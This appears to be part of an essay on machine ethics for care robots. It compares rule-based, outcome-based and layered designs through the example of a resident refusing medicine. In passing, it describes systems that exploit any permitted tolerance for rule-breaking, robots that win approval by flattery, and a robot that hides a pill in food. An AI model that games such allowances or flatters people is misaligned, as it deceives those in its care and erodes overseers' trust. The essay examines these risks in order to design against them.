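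The company justifies ElliQ's limits with a six-principle code of ethics. ElliQ must be honest about being a machine, act in the user's interest, never exploit the relationship to sell things, encourage contact with other people, share data only with explicit permission, and be discreet when visitors are present. The developers began by asking what kind of AI they would trust to live with their own parents. They preferred a shared code to an internal "ethics police" that approved every feature.

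None of the six principles mentions managing money. The ban on selling comes closest, and the code notes that users often trust and follow ElliQ's unprompted recommendations. This suggests a good consequentialist reason for a strict rule against managing money, because anyone who gained control of a trusted companion with access to a bank account could empty the account. But the rule would also prevent the robot from helping a user with poor eyesight pay her electricity bill, which Sorell and Draper would probably count as a loss of independence.

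The code is less clear about refusals. Its introduction states that the user's benefit is "always paramount" and that the user's wishes guide all decisions. These commitments conflict when Edith refuses her pill, and the code doesn't rank them. The code does protect her privacy better than the Andersons' notification principle, under which a robot reports any sufficiently harmful refusal. Under the code, ElliQ may tell Edith's daughter about a missed pill only if Edith has agreed to such messages. Berlinger and colleagues studied the company's documents, so their paper doesn't show how reliably ElliQ follows them.

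### Sava and a formula for moral judgement

*The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, describes a pilot study with Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot that offers conversation and emotional support. The researchers want to develop Sava for people with mild cognitive impairment, a greater decline in mental abilities than normal ageing would explain. The eleven older adults and nine family care partners who interacted with Sava cared most about compatibility and the quality of the conversation. Nearly all thought such robots could help with loneliness, but many worried that a robot might talk down to people.

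For harder decisions, such as whether to dispense medicine that a patient hasn't asked for, the team proposes the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. It judges a situation by the character of the person acting, the quality of the act and its likely results. A system of logic then turns the judgement into what the robot must, may or must not do.

If a robot hid Edith's pill in her jam, the motive would be kind, the act deceptive and the result uncertain. The model shows all three, which is better than a single score for welfare. But somebody still has to decide how much each part counts, as with Ross's duties. The pilot was about conversation and support, so it doesn't show whether the model would lead to good decisions about medicine.

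### Rules, outcomes or imitation

A robot's explanation is weak evidence of how it makes decisions. Sermanet and colleagues had their model cite the rule behind each verdict, which helps a nurse spot a bad interpretation, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice. Eide and Holt want certifiers to check whether a robot's stated reasons are consistent with its behaviour. A certifier could change a single detail of a case, such as one in which a robot has been hiding Edith's pill in her jam, and see whether the decision changes.

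| Change | If it follows rules | If it weighs outcomes | If it imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a rule against hiding pills | It stops | It stops only if breaking the rule would do more harm than good | It stops if people usually obey such rules |
| The chance that she finds out rises from 10% to 20% | It carries on | It stops, using the earlier invented figures | It may not react to the number |
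| The prompt mentions that she is mute | It carries on | It carries on unless this affects the results | It may treat her worse, as prejudiced people would |

A tester would have to run each version many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Real robots will probably show a mixture of all three patterns.

Present evidence suggests that language models start by imitating human judgements. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched those judgements 83.6% of the time without a constitution, and the label "untrustworthy" for mute people looks like a prejudice learned from human text. Written rules have some effect, since detailed constitutions kept the model's answers fairly close to human ones even when the prompt reversed its values. The evidence that these models weigh outcomes well is weaker. A robot has to predict the effects of an action before it can weigh them,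 and the best model in ASIMOV-2.0 misjudged those effects about a quarter of the time.

The same constitution can also produce different behaviour in different models. On the questions about injuries, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. If a supplier replaces the model in Edith's robot, its decisions about her pill can change even if its rules stay the same. The care home would need to repeat its tests after each update.

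## Combining rules and outcomes in layers

Most of the robots described so far use both rules and estimates of outcomes. A language model with the rule "Never put medicine in food" still has to estimate whether another reminder will help, and the Andersons' robots score autonomy alongside harm and benefit. The designs take five main forms, which differ in whether rules or estimates are applied first and which of them determines the final choice.

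| Form | What rules do | What outcomes do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Remove options | Rank the remaining ones | Arkin's military governor |
| Stopgap | Guide the robot until its calculation is complete | Decide | HedonMed |
| Weighing | Count as duties with a certain weight | Count as duties too | EthEl |
| Consultation | Give one verdict | Give another, and a human settles any disagreement | HERA |
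| Threshold | Hold while little is at stake | Take over when enough is at stake | The focus groups' view of Louis, who keeps falling |

Filter, stopgap and threshold designs are *layered architectures*, which apply rules and outcome calculations at different stages with a fixed order of priority, whereas a weighing design considers rules and outcomes together.

Under the Mental Capacity Act, carers in England already use a rule as a filter, deciding whether a refusal stands before they consider best interests. Some robots hardly combine rules and outcomes at all. Winfield's robots rely almost entirely on outcomes, and Shim and Arkin's mediator relies on rules.

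### Maximising within limits

The filter is easy to state exactly. Let *A* be all the actions open to the robot, and let *P* be the permissible set, the actions in *A* that break no rule. For each action *a*, the robot estimates the probability Pr(*o* | *a*) of every outcome *o*, and how good that outcome would be, *w*(*o*). It then chooses

the *a* in *P* with the highest Σ Pr(*o* | *a*) × *w*(*o*)

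where the sum covers all possible outcomes. A purely consequentialist robot would use the same formula with *A* in place of *P*.

If *P* is empty, the formula gives no answer, so the robot needs a fallback. Ranking the rules is a better fallback than "call the nurse", because an empty set means that some rule already forbids calling her. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) proposes a hierarchy of moral principles, each of which either shrinks the set of options or leaves it unchanged. With such a hierarchy, the robot can set aside its lowest-ranked rule, check again, and repeat until at least one action remains. It should also record which rules it set aside.

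In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) designed a filter for whole plans instead of single actions. Among the plans that pass a moral test, their system looks for the one that completes its task best. They criticise earlier ethical governors, including Shim and Arkin's and Winfield's, for considering only the next step. A robot that plans ahead could distinguish between fetching Emma one drink and fetching her a drink every day for a month.

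They offer three versions of the test:

- **Forbidden states.** The plan must have no chance at all of leading to a state on a list.
- **Duties.** Neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the plan's expected total penalty must stay within a set tolerance.
- **Examples.** Every action must match what a good person did in the same situation.

The team tested all three in simulations of a self-driving car. They measured the loss from having to pass the test, compared with the best plan with no test, and called it the "price of morality". On one trip, a ban on speeding led to a loss of 14.6%. Also banning normal speed among heavy pedestrian traffic raised the loss to 21.1%. The loss was also 21.1% when the car copied cautious drivers, whose example rules out the same behaviour. With duties, the loss fell from 16.1% to 7.9% as the tolerance rose from 3 to 9.

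A system that is allowed to break a rule to some extent while maximising something else will use that tolerance to gain more, rather than keep it as a margin for error. In the simulation, the car with the highest tolerance sometimes sped on its first road. A care robot that could break one promise a week would similarly tend to break one every week, when it gained most by doing so.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to build the same moral requirements into a car in two ways. Changing the numbers in the car's goal took them 45 minutes on average, and most of the resulting plans either broke the requirements or were needlessly slow. Stating the requirements separately took 24 minutes on average, and every plan was the best one that met them. The test was small and used a car rather than a care robot, but it supports keeping "Don't deceive Edith" out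 of the welfare score.

### Edith's refusal in five designs

The table below extends the earlier example of Edith's blood pressure pill. The figures are invented, and serious harm still scores −100. Asking again works a quarter of the time, and the nurse succeeds half the time. Other harms include annoyance, lost privacy, the risk that Edith finds the pill in her jam, and fear and injury from the use of force.

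| Option | Chance of serious harm | Other costs | Expected welfare | Scores for preventing harm, autonomy, honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept her refusal | 5% | 0 | −5 | −2, 2, 0 |
| Ask again later | 4% | −0.5 | −4.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Call the nurse | 3% | −1.2 | −4.2 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Hide the pill in jam | 1% | −3 | −4 | 2, −2, −2 |
| Restrain her and give it by force | 1% | −20 | −21 | −1, −2, 0 |

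The filter uses rules against deception and force to remove the last two options. Of the other three, calling the nurse has the highest expected welfare, so the robot calls her. The rules lower expected welfare by 0.2 points, from −4 to −4.2.

In the stopgap approach, the robot follows its rule against deception while it is still calculating, so it may first ask again. Once it finishes calculating, it hides the pill.

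The simplest way to weigh the duties is to multiply each one's score by a weight and add the results, although the Andersons' learned principles compare actions duty by duty instead. If all three duties have a weight of 1, asking again has the highest total, at 1. Raising the weight of preventing harm to 2.5 puts calling the nurse first, at 1.5, and raising it to 4 puts hiding the pill first, at 4, so whoever sets the weights decides whether the robot deceives her.

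Under **consultation**, the robot asks the nurse what to do when the welfare calculation favors hiding the pill in jam but the rule forbids it. In effect, it asks her for permission to hide the pill. The filter robot also contacts the nurse, but it reports a refusal and won't hide the pill even if she tells it to.

Suppose the robot uses a threshold and may break a rule only when doing so gains at least 20 points over the best permissible option. Hiding the pill gains 0.2 points, so the robot calls the nurse.

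Suppose the pill is a heart drug, and missing it carries a 60% chance of serious harm. Calling the nurse is then worth −31.7, while hiding the pill is still worth −4. The filter robot's rules still make it call the nurse, which is now 27.7 points worse than hiding the pill. The threshold robot hides the pill. It does not use force, which is worth −21, only 10.7 points better than calling the nurse.

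A loss of 27.7 points is hard to defend if the robot's rule finally decides what happens to Edith, but much easier if the rule binds only the robot. If Edith lacks capacity, the people responsible for her care can consider covert medication themselves, with whatever safeguards the law requires.

### Why put rules first

The case for hiding the pill still depends on how likely Edith is to find it. If the chance is 11% rather than 10%, calling the nurse is now the better option. A robot that always picks the option with the highest estimated value will also tend to pick options it has overestimated. The rule against deception forbids hiding the pill whatever the estimate.

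A consequentialist can be cautious too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can give a patient with a skin complaint drug A, which will help but not cure him. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which. If a cure scores 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, B and C are each worth 0 on average, so Jill should choose A. This reasoning works because Jill knows she can't tell B from C, so it wouldn't help a robot that was confidently wrong about how Edith feels.

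Rules also make the robot predictable, which protects Edith's trust in her food and helps the staff. Suppose the robot hides Edith's pill in her food at eight, and the nurse, who knows only that Edith refused it, persuades her to take another at ten. Edith gets a double dose, although both doses were meant to help her.

Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, use a similar problem to argue for their Partnership Principle, under which a human may work with an autonomous robot only if she knows or reasonably believes that it won't violate her own moral, ethical or legal obligations. They use Kant's story of a murderer at the door to illustrate why people who work together need to know which rules the others follow. A servant lies that the owner is out, but the owner has slipped out of the back door, and the murderer catches him there.

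Their other reason is that nobody should escape responsibility for a wrong by giving the job to someone with lower standards. A nurse who may not trick Edith may not send a robot to do it. Hutler and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Clinicians have a duty not to harm their patients, which sets a minimum standard for everything else they do.
2. They may delegate a task that could harm a patient only to a robot that won't violate this duty.
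3. So designers of healthcare robots must make them comply with it.

They don't claim that the principle applies everywhere. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into someone's toe doesn't make its owner guilty of kicking.

The argument is persuasive, but it is about what the robot does, not how it decides. A robot that only calculated welfare would meet the standard if the nurse had good reason to believe it would never harm a patient. In practice, a filter gives her a much better reason, because she can read the rules in advance but can't check every future calculation. The argument also applies less clearly to Emma, who owns her robot and gives it orders herself.

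Accountability is another advantage. Svegliato and colleagues want developers to document a machine's moral requirements and their limits, for example in the user manual. A care robot's manual could state that the robot never hides medicine but does report refusals. Hutler and colleagues want robots to explain which harm they were trying to avoid, so that people can tell an accident from a design decision. With a filter, the robot can easily explain why it didn't use the jam, but its choice between asking again and calling the nurse is harder to explain because it still depended on a difference of 0.3 points.

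The last argument concerns moral uncertainty. Suppose the manager of Edith's care home can't decide whether deceiving a resident is a serious wrong or merely a risk to her welfare. A ban on hiding the blood pressure pill prevents a serious wrong if deception is one, and loses 0.2 points if only welfare matters. As a precaution, the ban therefore sacrifices little welfare for that pill, but not for the heart drug. This reasoning assumes that the manager can compare a wrong with a loss of welfare, and philosophers disagree about whether and how that is possible.

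### When doing nothing is the worst choice

A robot that has only prohibitions can always obey them by standing still. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, makes the same point as Hooker and Kim, that not acting is also a moral choice.

The filter partly solves this problem, because doing nothing is one of the options and the robot ranks it with the others. In Edith's case, accepting her refusal and leaving ranks lowest on welfare of the three permissible options. But the ranking can't bring back an option that a rule has removed. If a rule forbids the robot from ever touching a resident without her consent, and Edith is unconscious and sliding out of her chair, the robot can call for help but can't catch her.

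Hutler and colleagues extend the duty not to harm to cover some failures to act. If a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, it causes the infection that follows, because removing the sponge was part of its task. A robot's responsibility to prevent harm therefore depends on its job and abilities. A robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for catching someone who falls on the second floor, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it detects the fall. They add that a robot may have no such responsibility for risks that a competent adult chooses to take.

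They also point out that "harm" needs interpretation. A robot surgeon must treat the planned incision as acceptable and a nicked artery as harm, although both are cuts. A care robot that bathes Edith will sometimes make her uncomfortable, and it has to distinguish the ordinary discomfort of a bath from harm.

Designers could instead write exceptions into the rules, such as "Never touch a resident without consent, unless she is unconscious and about to fall." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontological ethics describes a general version of this approach, in which a full statement of each duty already contains its exceptions, so duties never really conflict. Many philosophers find it ad hoc because people usually discover the exceptions afterwards, which for a robot may mean after an accident. Each exception also gives Edith more to remember about what the robot might do.

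### How much risk breaks a rule

"Never put medicine in food" concerns an act the robot controls, so it can usually tell whether it is about to break the rule. "Never harm a resident" is different, because almost anything the robot does could hurt someone. If taking even a tiny risk of harm broke this rule, the robot could never help Edith walk to the bathroom.

Designers have defined the limit in different ways. Svegliato and colleagues' test for forbidden states allows no risk. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) counts an action as permissible only if every possible future that could follow from it is acceptable, by standards that depend on the ethical theories in use. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) filters out actions likely to break a moral constraint, so that the robot remains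 "sufficiently unlikely" to violate it. The last approach is the most practical, but someone has to decide what probability of a violation is low enough.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises a well-known problem for any fixed limit on acceptable risk. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting a skier will stop his avalanche. It is permissible to shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose, but absolutely forbidden to shoot one who doesn't know he is doing it. Suppose the highest acceptable risk of shooting an innocent person is 10%, and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permissible, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so shooting both is forbidden. Judging each shot separately would avoid this conflict, but it would then be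 permissible to shoot the skiers with two bullets and forbidden to shoot them both with one.

This problem arises every day with care robots. Suppose a robot has a 0.8% chance of causing a fall each time it helps a resident walk, and the limit on that risk is 1%. Helping one resident is permissible, but helping two carries a combined risk of about 1.6%, which exceeds the limit.

The philosophers Aboodi, Borer and Enoch propose applying the limit to each person separately, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This solves the problem of the two residents, but not the problem of one resident who walks every day. After a year of daily walks, the chance that the robot has caused her at least one fall is 1 − 0.992³⁶⁵, or about 95%. Under the proposal, it is also better to expose many people to a risk just below the limit than one person to a risk just above it, even if someone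 in the larger group is almost certain to get hurt.

A robot could avoid a fixed limit by minimizing the chance of a violation before considering anything else, but it would then leave Edith in bed to avoid the smallest chance of dropping her. It could also give violations a very large but finite penalty and cap how much good can count in the other direction. If killing an innocent person scores −1,000 and saving any number of lives scores at most 100, the robot may never take an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but it may take up to a 10% risk of doing so to save enough people. This is a sensible way to handle risk, but it turns the rule into a large number in a calculation, which Svegliato and colleagues wanted to avoid.

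Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, offers a principled limit. Someone has a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Tarsney treats keeping a promise as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Now suppose the chance that there was a promise is 50%:

- Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance.
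- Each has a 50% chance of being worth at least 20.
- Only painting can be infinitely good.

For every level of value, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach it, so there is no good reason to choose the game. This no longer holds if the chance of a promise is below 50%, because the game is then more likely than painting to be worth at least 20. In this simplest case, the 50% limit therefore follows from the comparison, and nobody has to choose it.

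This answers the objection that any limit must be arbitrary, but 50% is far too high for a care home. A robot that used only this test could go ahead with a plan that had a 40% chance of violating an absolute duty to Edith. A care home needs a stricter limit, which would have to be justified in some other way.

The home could look at how it shares out risks instead of at a single number. Under a principle from Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits her. Edith's daily walks probably meet this condition, because she is the one who might fall and also the one who stays mobile. A robot that hurried her along to reach the next resident sooner would be less likely to meet it. Edith's attitude to risk may matter too. Lara Buchak argues that people who make risky choices for someone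 should use that person's attitude, while Luc Bovens argues that they may reasonably be more cautious than that person is.

### How much good justifies breaking a rule

A threshold robot needs another number, which sets how much must be at stake before it breaks a rule. The underlying view, which philosophers call *threshold deontology*, holds that people must keep to their duties even when breaking them would do somewhat more good, but not when keeping to them would be disastrous. Many people find this more plausible than an absolute rule or pure consequentialism. They think it is wrong to deceive Edith for a slightly better blood pressure reading, but perhaps not to save her life.

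Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's complaint that thresholds are hopelessly ad hoc, added only to save deontology from its worst counterexamples. The invented threshold of 20 points has this problem. With the figures for Edith's pill, the robot starts hiding the pill when missing a dose carries about a 45% chance of serious harm. At 44% it must not deceive her, even though the deception would be the same.

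A speed limit is just as sharp a line and is still useful. Someone has to pick it, even though 31 miles an hour isn't much more dangerous than 30. A care home can defend a threshold in the same way if the people who live with it help to set it and can change it. Hutler and colleagues similarly think that society must use democratic institutions to settle some of the trade-offs robots make. This makes a threshold legitimate without showing that it is correct. A threshold also weakens the protection that rules offer against errors in prediction, because a robot that overestimates the stakes can break a rule it should have followed.

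Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated robot has two rules. It must obey the resident, and it must report to a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. It can break a rule only if similar cases judged by an experienced care practitioner support doing so, and if the expected effects on autonomy, wellbeing and risk stay within limits set by its "character". Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters in six versions of a scenario in which the resident refuses medicine. When the medicine was vital, such as insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as the resident broke his first promise to take it.

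The characters made a difference when less was at stake. In one case, a resident has already missed two doses of something like a painkiller. A robot with a moderate character keeps reminding him, because only recording his refusal would be too bad for his wellbeing and calling the care worker would interfere too much with his autonomy. Each limit seems reasonable alone, but together they make the robot nag. Two ethicists rated its behaviour 3 and 2 out of 5.

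### When no option is left or nobody answers

In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, the rules left one poor option, but in other cases they leave none. Svegliato and colleagues call a system "unrealizable" if no plan passes its moral test, and advise its developer to reconsider the design. This is good advice before the robot enters the home, but a conflict may first appear when the robot is already in use. Suppose a robot must never leave a resident who is in danger and must always answer an emergency call. If a resident is trying to climb out of bed and could fall when the alarm sounds next door, the robot can't follow both rules. Ranking them tells the robot what to do, but then the lower-ranked rule isn't absolute.

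Calling a human is the usual solution, and consultation designs depend on it. Hutler and colleagues want robots to leave ethically complex tasks to trained professionals. They even doubt that a robot should judge whether a patient's decision is autonomous or challenge that decision, as the Andersons thought a health worker sometimes should. But a call helps only if someone responds. With the earlier figures, calling the nurse is better than asking Edith again only if the nurse responds at least 85% of the time. If the nurse responds half the time, calling is worth −5.2, worse than accepting Edith's refusal.

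A robot that escalates a decision to staff therefore needs a deadline for their reply and a default action if none comes. For the blood pressure pill, it could wait half an hour, record the refusal and try again at lunch. For the heart drug, it should call a second person and then the emergency services. If the night shift rarely answers, the robot will usually follow these defaults, so the home should examine them as carefully as the rules.

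### What both kinds of rule may miss

Care ethicists object to all five designs because they think morality starts with relationships between particular people, rather than with rules or welfare calculations. For them, good care means noticing and responding to what the person being cared for needs. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) summarises how the political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into phases. Carers notice a need, take responsibility for it, do the work, and then find out how the person responds. A later addition, "caring with", covers trust and solidarity among citizens who look after one another.

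The robots in this example do worst in the fourth phase. In the table, Edith's refusal is an obstacle to giving her a pill, and none of the options involves finding out why she refused. She may find the tablet hard to swallow, or miss the nurse who used to bring it. Tronto also doesn't accept following a professional code as an excuse for incompetent care, and the excuse would be just as weak for a robot that kept all its rules while Edith grew more frightened.

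Consequentialists can reply that a proper welfare calculation already counts fear and loneliness, and deontologists can say that attentiveness may be a duty. Both replies are fair, but they work only if the robot notices what is wrong. Relationships alone are also not a reliable safeguard, because Edith depends on her carers and a warm relationship can become controlling. Rules against deception and force protect her most when that happens.

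The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe has turned Tronto's ideas into values for designing care robots: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Pirni and colleagues think principles are needed as well, partly because robots can't feel empathy. They propose two, autonomy and vulnerability, which guide the robot without dictating what it does. The robot would also learn from people's approval and disapproval, which Pirni and colleagues call "synthetic sensitivity".

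The combination is appealing, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do when Edith refuses care. Pirni and colleagues give neither principle priority, even in extreme conflicts, so the robot still has to choose when Edith's autonomy is a reason to leave her alone and her vulnerability is a reason to call the nurse. Edith's approval is also a poor guide, since she may not complain when something is wrong, and a robot could win her approval by telling her what she wants to hear.

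Care ethics may be more useful for improving the list of options before the robot applies any rule or calculation. Suppose the robot first asks Edith what is wrong with the pill, and there is a 60% chance that her answer leads to something she will accept, such as a liquid version. The chance of serious harm then falls to 2.6%, and the expected welfare is −2.6. Asking first breaks no rule and has a higher expected welfare than any option in the table, including the jam.
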